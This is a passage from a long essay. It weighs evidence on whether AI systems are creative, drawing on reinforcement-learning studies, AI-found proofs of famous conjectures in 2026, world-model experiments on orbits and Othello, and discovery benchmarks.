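Abdulsalam and colleagues' result is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure the model lacked before. The procedure still combines known steps, so it's unclear how much it counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. A base model may be able to do every step of a solution but almost never complete them all, and training can make it succeed far more often. Because the solution fails if any step fails, the probabilities multiply. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts.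 If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds about 35% of the time.

Small changes to a model's choices can also have large effects. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but wherever its first choice of token differed from that of the model trained with reinforcement learning, they substituted the trained model's choice. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. That word presumably adds no mathematical knowledge, so some of the improvement must come from getting the model to use what it already knew.

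On balance, reinforcement learning in academic experiments has mostly made models more reliable, and has sometimes combined old steps into procedures that the base model would almost never produce. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading companies can afford. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training also matters. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, before the model had studied worked solutions to the same questions, helped it solve more problems even when it had many attempts.

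Almost any string of tokens has some probability of appearing, so in a sense every proof is "already in the base model", just as every possible program is on Solomonoff's list. But a proof's presence there matters only if someone could find it. With a verifier, a proof that appears once in 1,000 attempts is easy to find, while one that appears once in 10³⁰ attempts is practically impossible to find. Training that made the second kind of proof as likely as the first would have created something, even if it did so by adjusting probabilities. However this dispute turns out, it concerns what is new to the model, and mathematicians can have known such a solution for a long time.

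### Are reasoning models already hybrids?

Advocates of hybrids often cite the success of reasoning models as support for their approach. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC test in December 2024, Chollet guessed that it worked by searching through possible chains of thought, which he regarded as a kind of program search. In July 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated combining neural networks with symbols, because both models did better when they could run code. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that generate many candidates and use a separate network to choose among them, and LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs".

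A reasoning model working alone isn't a hybrid, because the system has no component separate from the model. The same model becomes part of a hybrid system when it can run its code against a set of tests, as coding agents routinely do, or send a proof to the proof checker Lean and revise it when Lean reports an error.

Sutton and Chollet seem to have been right that models needed more than imitation. Pretraining alone did not produce good reasoners, and some of the largest recent gains came from adding a way to score attempts. But the additions have been fairly simple, such as a code interpreter or a set of tests, and the ideas still come from the learned model. Models also learned to write programs with many variables without anyone building the variables Marcus argued for into the network. Supporters of scaling can also point out that Sutton recommended search as well as learning in "The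 Bitter Lesson", so his argument would predict larger models with more search.

Reasoning models also weaken Sutton's claim that language models can't evaluate what they generate. The model that solved the coffee-bean riddle checked its own guesses, with no outside verifier. A model may make the same errors in checking as in guessing, so its checks are less reliable than a proof checker's. But the riddle example shows that models can learn to evaluate their guesses, at least partly. The success of reasoning models gives the least support to the most ambitious additions, such as LeCun's new architecture and Sutton's continual learning. It doesn't show that they are unnecessary, though, because today's models still can't learn steadily from months in a job as a new employee would.

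### The limits of a fixed evaluator

Sutton's variation, evaluation and selective retention look much like the conjecture and criticism that Deutsch describes, and Donald Campbell, a psychologist Sutton credits, drew on Popper. Sutton and Deutsch disagree about where the evaluation comes from. Sutton says that AI will be fully autonomous only when it has an explicit goal provided by people, and he urges researchers to share their goals with their machines. Deutsch would call a system that cannot reject its goal obedient, and he thinks obedience is incompatible with general intelligence.

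AlphaEvolve's user usually writes the evaluator. The system could find a 593rd sphere, but it couldn't decide that the kissing problem was the wrong one to work on, or that a slightly worse arrangement was more interesting because its pattern might extend to other dimensions. Mathematicians constantly make such judgements, as Georgiev and colleagues did when they chose the 67 problems and decided which results deserved a closer look.

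The history of astronomy shows why this could matter in science. LeCun mentions that some planets occasionally appear to move backwards across the sky, and that this makes sense once we realise that the Earth is also a planet and sometimes overtakes them. But when Copernicus proposed this in 1543, his predictions were not much more accurate than those of the old Earth-centred system. An evaluator that scored theories only on accuracy would have given the two similar scores. Rewarding simplicity as well might not have helped, since Copernicus still needed many small circles to make his orbits fit. His theory was better because it explained what the old one had to assume, and astronomers argued for decades before agreeing on how much that should count.

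An engineer might respond by letting the system propose new evaluators as well. Something would then have to evaluate those, and if that evaluator were fixed, Deutsch's objection would apply to it too. People don't seem to rely on a fixed final standard. They criticise each of their standards in the light of the others, and can revise any of them. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this, and Deutsch takes that as a sign that the central idea is still missing. But language models train on text that includes centuries of argument about what makes a good theory, and a model might learn from it how to revise standards as well as apply them. No experiment with AlphaEvolve or AlphaProof tests that possibility, because in both systems people fixed the standard beforehand.

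Deutsch's objection probably matters least in mathematics. A proof that Lean accepts remains valid even if mathematicians change their minds about which theorems are interesting, so a machine can make more progress with a fixed evaluator in mathematics than in almost any other field.

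## What AI proofs in mathematics show about creativity

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These proofs are the best evidence so far on whether AI has created something new in the sense its critics require. They don't show that AI could do the same in physics or history, because Deutsch's objection to fixed objectives matters least in mathematics.

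Mathematicians do at least four things. They choose a question, invent constructions that might help answer it, prove the answer, and explain why it holds. Until recently, someone who proved a hard theorem had nearly always invented some of the constructions and could explain the result, so a proof was good evidence of those abilities too. An AI can do some of these things without being able to do the others.

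### How the proofs came about

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results at once, on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the release, focusing on the proof of Subhash Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a label, and every link has a rule that determines the label at one end from the label at the other. If all the rules can hold together, finding the labels is easy, because you can try each label at one point and follow the links to get the rest. Khot conjectured that when a few rules have to fail and there are enough possible labels, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a network where 99% of the rules can hold together from one where at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least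 as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

This limits what programs can do on many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. If each whole number x independently had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the gap between the expected and actual counts never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted, which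 is about the gap that chance alone would produce.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Their argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler relative of the problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose there are N solutions. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at each of them m times over, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when repeated ones count separately, so

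mN ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

A large m gives a tight limit on N. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the primes.

Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a toy problem and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations from the theory of highly symmetric functions. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge says he has little mastery of this part of the theory, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

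Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that the permanent seems to lack. Valiant conjectured that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic proved that a circuit needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c, and OpenAI's bound has 5/4 instead of 4/3. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every such power.

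In the same post, Aaronson describes a method that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method runs in time proportional to the network's size and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, with minimal intellectual help from them. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

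People contributed much more to the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down after a smooth start. In September OpenAI released a proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that there is a dispute about how much credit OpenAI deserves, but everyone involved agrees that the proof built on an approach by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

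| Result (2026) | What people contributed | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | The basic approach; further contributions are in dispute | A 166-page solution |
| Unique Games, 6 October | The conjecture, and earlier work that the paper cites | A new construction and the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | The toy problem, and the choice of where to apply it | The long chain of theta lifts and much of the technical argument |
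| VP differs from VNP, 23 November | The conjecture; Aaronson doesn't say what the companies' staff added | Two similar proofs |
| Cheapest connecting network, 23 November | Checking, simplifying and clarifying | All the main ideas |

### Were the constructions new?

Dana Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. On the night of OpenAI's release, she texted her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Aaronson published the messages.

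A code here writes each label as a long, redundant string. If the string is redundant enough, a test that reads only a couple of positions will catch most attempts to cheat. Researchers had tried several codes, including the long code and a shorter version called the short code. Moshkovitz recognised neither in OpenAI's proof, which uses what she called a "crazy recursive construction".

These were first impressions, and she had not worked through the proof. But an expert who knows what people have tried is well placed to notice something unfamiliar. She wasn't trying to flatter OpenAI either, and wrote that much of the paper didn't make sense, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that nobody could read it without help from AI.

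Some of the other results contradicted prevailing opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its data if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's models proved that it could, although most experts expected the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow the best methods for certain logic problems must be. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would not have found these results. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert commentators at first took for a mistake.

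A critic can answer that the models still only recombined existing ideas. Stepanov's method and theta lifts both came from people, and both proofs about VP and VNP end with diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, makes the related argument that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries, because the models learn from them.

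But human mathematicians also learn from those theories, and Deutsch rejects the claim that creativity is "just" mixing things together. The definition of explanatory creativity used so far also fits mathematics poorly. It requires that a new explanation not be derivable from existing knowledge, but every theorem follows from the axioms, so if we read it strictly, no proof has ever been creative. A more sensible reading counts a result as creative if people could not have found it by routine use of known methods. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly meets that standard, because many excellent mathematicians tried and failed to find one for more than 160 years.

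It is more telling that two companies' AI systems proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day, with arguments that Aaronson thought looked similar. This suggests that the ingredients for the proof were within reach of any sufficiently capable system. But Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, at roughly the same time and from much the same ingredients, and people don't usually conclude from this that they weren't creative.

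Thomas argued that when a person and a language model seem creative together, the credit belongs to the person. This argument fits the Navier–Stokes case fairly well. It fits the Riemann proof less well, because Claude proposed the chain in an area that Alpöge hadn't mastered. It hardly fits the cheapest-network result at all.

A simple result can be hard to find when there are many candidates to search. Alpöge also used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when other polynomials can reverse a set of polynomial formulas. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the counterexample as remarkably simple and suggests that the hard part was finding a good way to search an enormous number of candidates. People can check the counterexample, but it doesn't obviously explain anything beyond itself.

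There is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can invent new constructions, but a new construction might still be a poor explanation. Moshkovitz suspects that there may be another proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, using a more natural code based on half-spaces. If a completely different code would work just as well, the strange code in the existing proof may be easy to vary, which Deutsch considers a fault in an explanation. Claude's chain of √X theta lifts seems harder to vary. Alpöge found its length surprising, but in hindsight he couldn't see what else it could have been.

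### Proof without understanding

Nobody has a good reason to doubt that the Riemann proof, which is about 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after Alpöge released it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independently written program went through 1,484,729 definitions and statements and found no errors.

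AI systems can also prove less famous theorems whose proofs they could not have read. Tao describes a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but never put online. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged that at least one of four AI systems had given a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

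Four days after Alpöge's announcement, The Register quoted Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has championed Lean for years: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that a person reading the proof's code at the speed of ordinary prose would need more than 13 working years to finish. Claude also wrote a draft in English, which Alpöge chose not to publish. The draft spelled out elementary facts, such as, at the start of its first theorem, that a number other than ½ must be either more or less than ½. Alpöge put its length at about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

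In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a text nobody can understand should not count as a proof. Proof is special, they say, because someone who follows it can, at least in principle, see for themselves that the conclusion is true instead of having to trust an expert. This is only possible if people can understand proofs and share the ideas in them.

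De Toffoli and Duede propose a new ideal, in which a proof has to give people insight as well as establish that a statement is true. They propose it in response to an obvious objection, which draws on the usual account of why ordinary proofs work despite their many gaps and small mistakes. On that account, someone could expand each ordinary proof into a formal proof with every step explicit, so a Lean proof is the ideal and an ordinary proof is only a sketch of it. De Toffoli and Duede answer that a computer can check a formal proof without anybody understanding it, so formal proofs leave out something that mathematicians want.

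This explains well why mathematicians value proofs, but it is less convincing as a definition of proof. Nobody could read Alpöge's code, but as Cutts argues, anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable checker has to accept that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a 940-page attempt written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found that 293 of its statements were false as printed, and showed that it didn't prove the hypothesis because the argument depended on a step equivalent to it.

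Tao reaches a conclusion similar to De Toffoli and Duede's without redefining proof. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. In the last stage, which Tao considers the most valuable, mathematicians give a result its "right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to related results and teach it to students. He thinks mathematicians should regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

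Tao also explains why mathematicians seldom had to spell this out before. Solving problems, developing theories and training students used to go together, so mathematicians could judge progress by the number of hard problems solved. He warns that this measure could now fail under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people target it. A system trained to produce proofs can solve more problems without the understanding that used to come with them, just as the orbit network learned to predict planets without learning gravity.

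### Can there be an explanation that nobody understands yet?

Buzzard's remark describes what people knew in November 2026, so it doesn't rule out an explanation in the proof. Modern scholars couldn't read Linear B, a Greek script more than three thousand years old, until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. The clay tablets written in it had contained accounts of sheep, oil and wages all along. The 17 million lines might likewise contain a good explanation of why the primes are spread so evenly.

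Some theorems may have no short explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. Many mathematicians still feel that the proof shows that this is true without really showing why.

Work done in the days after Alpöge's announcement suggests that the Riemann proof is not like that. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a version about 58 times shorter, with roughly 300,000 lines, and a compact edition with 76,000. A proof that consisted mainly of separate cases would probably not shrink that much. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method within ten days to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its result depends on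 three published theorems. An idea that works beyond the problem it was made for is more likely to explain something.

Even so, by the end of November people had not worked through the central part of the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it fully proves. Readers can follow the outline of the argument, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

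AI did much of the work on both the shorter version and the guide, so people don't do all the explaining. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model to state exactly what the new code guaranteed, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. But Tao calls AI's record as an explainer "decidedly mixed". He finds that AI-written proofs give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the interesting ones, or even obscure them.

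Tao also thinks a proof can be written too smoothly. When people write up a difficult step, they often leave signs of the difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled angrily through Jean Bourgain's papers, but doing so taught him how Bourgain thought. A model could perhaps learn to imitate such signs, but they would help readers only if they marked the steps that were really hard.

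For Deutsch, it also matters how an explanation came about. A program might produce text containing a good explanation without having guessed at it and criticised it as an explanation. The Lean code doesn't settle this, because it records only the finished argument. The conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be much better evidence. If they show Claude proposing a shorter chain, finding out why it fails and changing the idea for that reason, then Claude was doing something very like conjecture and criticism. Thousands of unrelated attempts and one success would weaken the case that this was explanatory creativity.

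### Who chose the questions?

People chose all the famous problems in the table. Critics see this as an important limit, since inventing a good question can be harder than answering it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career in which the difficulty of the proof was a poor measure of the result's value. He considers one theorem in an old preprint his second-best result, although its proof takes only a few pages and he knew at once that it would be straightforward. The hard part was to sense that something like it ought to be true, then find definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later used those definitions in a 700-page book.

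AI systems can produce questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that AI had sometimes come up with a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with very little help from people. A model can also find a worthwhile result while trying to do something else. Before the successful proof, Anthropic had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved something else, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had recognised that the result was worth reporting, though a person had chosen the problem it was working on.

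A much harder test is whether an AI has posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström answers that AI can't pass it yet, almost by definition. Mathematicians take years to decide that a problem is important, and the best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year. The history of the hypothesis supports him. When Bernhard Riemann wrote it down in 1859, he said he had set aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts because he didn't need one for what he was doing. Nobody could have known then that it would become the most famous problem in mathematics.

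This answers the demand for another Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't show that AI can choose good problems. An expert can often tell within weeks that a question is promising, long before it is famous. Systems that can produce hundreds of major proofs at once have had time to propose plenty of promising questions, yet none of the best-known results of autumn 2026 answers a question that an AI posed. That may be because the companies asked for solutions to famous problems, which impress the public and investors. The record shows what the models did with problems people gave them, but it is little evidence of which problems they would choose on their own.

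Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) that machines can help people explore and evaluate questions but, however good they become, can't decide what matters to us. This is true, but it would be equally true of a brilliant human mathematician from another planet. His claim is about who has the authority to set the goals of human mathematics, and a machine could lack that authority and still be very good at finding deep questions.

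### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Some defenders of AI are tired of arguments like these. In September, Aaronson complained of a "shell game" in which people falsely claim they never doubted AI could do the latest impressive thing, then promise to reconsider when it does the next one. He also says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if machines were solving Millennium Prize problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says that for three decades people had named a proof of this hypothesis, more than any other mathematical result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. According to Yudkowsky, just a week before the proof appeared, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

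The complaint is fair to anyone who said that proving the hypothesis would need real creativity and then, once AI had proved it, decided that it hadn't. But some people who ask for understanding set that standard before the proof. Cutts reports that, a year before it, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he wouldn't regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof at all. In 1994 William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics, not by how many theorems they produce. Tao gave his lecture in July 2026, four months before Alpöge's announcement. AI hasn't yet met the standards these people set.

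Braverman openly defends moving the goalposts as part of mathematicians' job. If someone discovered how to make gold at noon, he writes, nobody would criticise appraisers for lowering its price by dinner. In the same way, mathematicians can value proofs less once machines make them easy to produce. This is a reasonable policy for awarding jobs and prizes. But valuing proofs less doesn't change what a system had to be able to do to produce one, so it isn't evidence of whether that system was creative.

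People can also change their standards because they have learned something. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, which taught them about chess as well as machines. Critics could similarly conclude from the Riemann proof that much more mathematics can be done without explanatory creativity than anyone realised. For this to be more than an excuse, they should explain what the models did instead, as people could explain that Deep Blue searched through possible moves, and say in advance what result would change their minds.

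### What would settle it

An AI could pose a fruitful problem, and mathematicians could find out within years, rather than a century, whether it had. They could ask several models and several human experts to propose questions in the same field, remove the names, and have other experts rate them. Five years later, they could see which questions had led to new methods or to results in other areas. The models would have to choose their questions without hints from people. The organisers would have to count the bad questions too, because a system that proposes a million questions will produce a few good ones by luck.

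The other possibility is that an AI supplies the short conceptual proof that Tao calls the right one. The simpler problem that Stepanov worked on shows what this could look like. André Weil proved the central result in the 1940s, using algebraic geometry that he had to develop for it. Stepanov found his much more elementary method in 1969, and by 1973, about three decades after Weil's proof, Enrico Bombieri had turned it into a proof only a few pages long. Alpöge expects short arguments for the Riemann hypothesis to follow the first proof fairly quickly.

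If a model finds a proof first, the proof should be short enough for an expert to read in a few weeks, and its main idea should help with problems that nobody mentioned to the model. The model should also be able to identify which parts of the argument could change. If it did all this without a person pointing it to the idea, Deutsch would find it hard to deny that it had created an explanation. If models keep producing millions of correct lines while people keep producing the short proofs, his view will look much stronger than it did in November.

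Awarding the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis would show that people had come to understand the proof, but not whether the explanation came from Claude or from one of them. On 4 December, Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) quoted Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, as saying that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported that the institute requires mathematicians to understand the proof as well as verify it.

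Mathematicians would need to see how people and models arrived at an explanation to work out where it came from. Tao complains that companies announce their successes without their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts a system made or how much help people gave it. The companies could publish these details for the next major proof, along with the full record of the conversations that led to it.

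## Whether models find the laws and rules behind what they observe

No program can verify a theory of the physical world the way a proof checker verifies a theorem, because physicists have only observations to go on, and very different mechanisms can produce the same observations. A network that learns to predict its data might therefore find the mechanism that produced them, or something else that predicts just as well. Defenders of scaling expect a large enough network with varied enough data to find the mechanism. Deutsch expects it to fail, because he thinks theories never come from observations. Researchers can test whether networks find the mechanism by training them on data whose mechanism they already know.

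### Ellipses without gravity

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits could predict where planets would go, but not the forces on them. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. In one test of forces, the researchers gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and trained it to fill in the rest. Newton's law is

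F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When the researchers searched for formulas that matched the network's answers in simulated solar systems, one of the results was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

The strange formulas mainly show that the network's forces were wrong and followed no single rule. They are not evidence that the network held these formulas as theories, because a formula search returns something for any set of numbers, however scattered. But the test could be passed. When the researchers gave a very simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, along with the same examples of forces, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

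The researchers also accounted for the planets' masses, which the network would have needed to work out the forces. The orbits contain almost no information about mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow the same path round the sun. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training examples, which left only the distance to vary, but the network still failed.

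Liu and colleagues found a likely cause in the way positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the network treats neighbouring tokens as unrelated, so it has to learn from the data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network can't work out a force that depends on them.

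Continuous coordinates corrected the map, but the network still fitted ellipses unless Liu and colleagues shortened its history from 100 positions to two. The network with 100 positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. On this task, training for accurate prediction therefore favoured fitting Kepler's ellipses over calculating Newton's forces.

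That result is a problem for Branwen's argument that ideal prediction requires understanding, but it may depend on how narrow the training data were. Every planet in the data moved in an ellipse, so a model could predict the orbits by fitting ellipses alone. Ellipses would be useless for predicting cannonballs, tides or the path of a comet that passes close to Jupiter, whereas Newton's law applies to all of them. A defender of scaling should expect a network trained on all of these to switch from fitting ellipses to calculating forces, without anyone shortening its input. If the network kept using a separate method for each kind of motion however much data it received, that would support Deutsch.

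Large language models are in a different position, because they have read Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025, including o3, a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Someone who multiplied each outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun would have got nearly the same number ten times, and could then have calculated the remaining forces. The models mostly did badly. The test covered only five solar systems, and current models are much stronger. Still, the models could certainly have recited the law, so they failed to recognise that it applied.

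### A board that nobody described

Earlier work on the board game Othello had seemed to show that learning to predict does lead a model to the mechanism behind its data. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a network trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its internal numbers.

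They also changed those numbers as if a disc had been flipped, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This tested whether the network used the numbers, since researchers can sometimes find patterns in a network that don't affect its output. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) adds that the network represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. This suits a predictor because the rules are the same for both players. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar representations of the board in seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy.

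Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result when they tested what Othello networks could do with the board. They trained one kind of network a little further to draw the board after each move. It often got some of the discs wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. The network seemed to have recovered little more of the board than it needed to predict legal moves. But learning to predict moves did help with some other tasks. After further training to identify which player had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't.

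The orbit and Othello results are more consistent than they look, because in both cases the network learned roughly as much of the mechanism as its predictions required. Predicting legal Othello moves requires knowing most of the board, but continuing an elliptical orbit doesn't require knowing about gravity. Language models have to predict text about almost everything, so this pattern gives some reason to expect them to learn many mechanisms. It gives less reason to expect them to learn the mechanism a new theory would describe, because no existing text depends on it.

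### Experiments in invented worlds

The networks trained on orbits and Othello received their data passively. When two theories fit the data, physicists look for an experiment where the theories predict different results, and a language model working as an agent can do the same. The model may already have learned the answer in training, so researchers have invented worlds with unfamiliar physics.

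*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds. In one, the force between particles regularly reverses direction. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones, as dark matter does. The model chooses where to put test particles and how fast they move, receives slightly noisy measurements, and can repeat this for several rounds. It then submits a program that predicts the motion and a short explanation in words. Another language model marks the explanation against a rubric written by experts. To pass, a model needs both accurate predictions and a nearly complete explanation.

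The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five. GPT-5.5 passed 36% within five. The two models' average marks for explanation were almost the same, but GPT-5.5's prediction error was only about a fifth as large. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Claude Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds, the most they tried.

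GPT-5.5 was thus behaving a little like the astronomers who added more circles to the old Earth-centred system, while Claude Opus 4.7 was a little more like someone looking for a new system. Both models learned more from experiments they had designed than from experiments with randomly placed particles, so their choice of experiments helped. They failed most often when the world had a hidden part, such as an extra dimension or a kind of particle they couldn't see. The marker was also a Claude model and may have favoured Claude Opus 4.7, although it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the two models had fewer rounds.

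Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues of AI agents working in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and changed their minds in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. This happened even when their final answers were right. Popper's account of science depends on people noticing when a guess has failed, so by his standard these agents were better at conjecture than at criticism.

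### Games without instructions

The models in Wiemann and colleagues' worlds were at least told to find a law. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of video games that come with no instructions, built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a square. The player has to try things and watch what changes to work out the rules, including what the keys do and what the shapes are, and to guess the goal.

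Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers used only general ideas, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". To make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck, they ran players that pressed keys at random for up to a million moves.

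The score depends on how few moves a player needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. People solved all of the games, but a typical person did not solve every one efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

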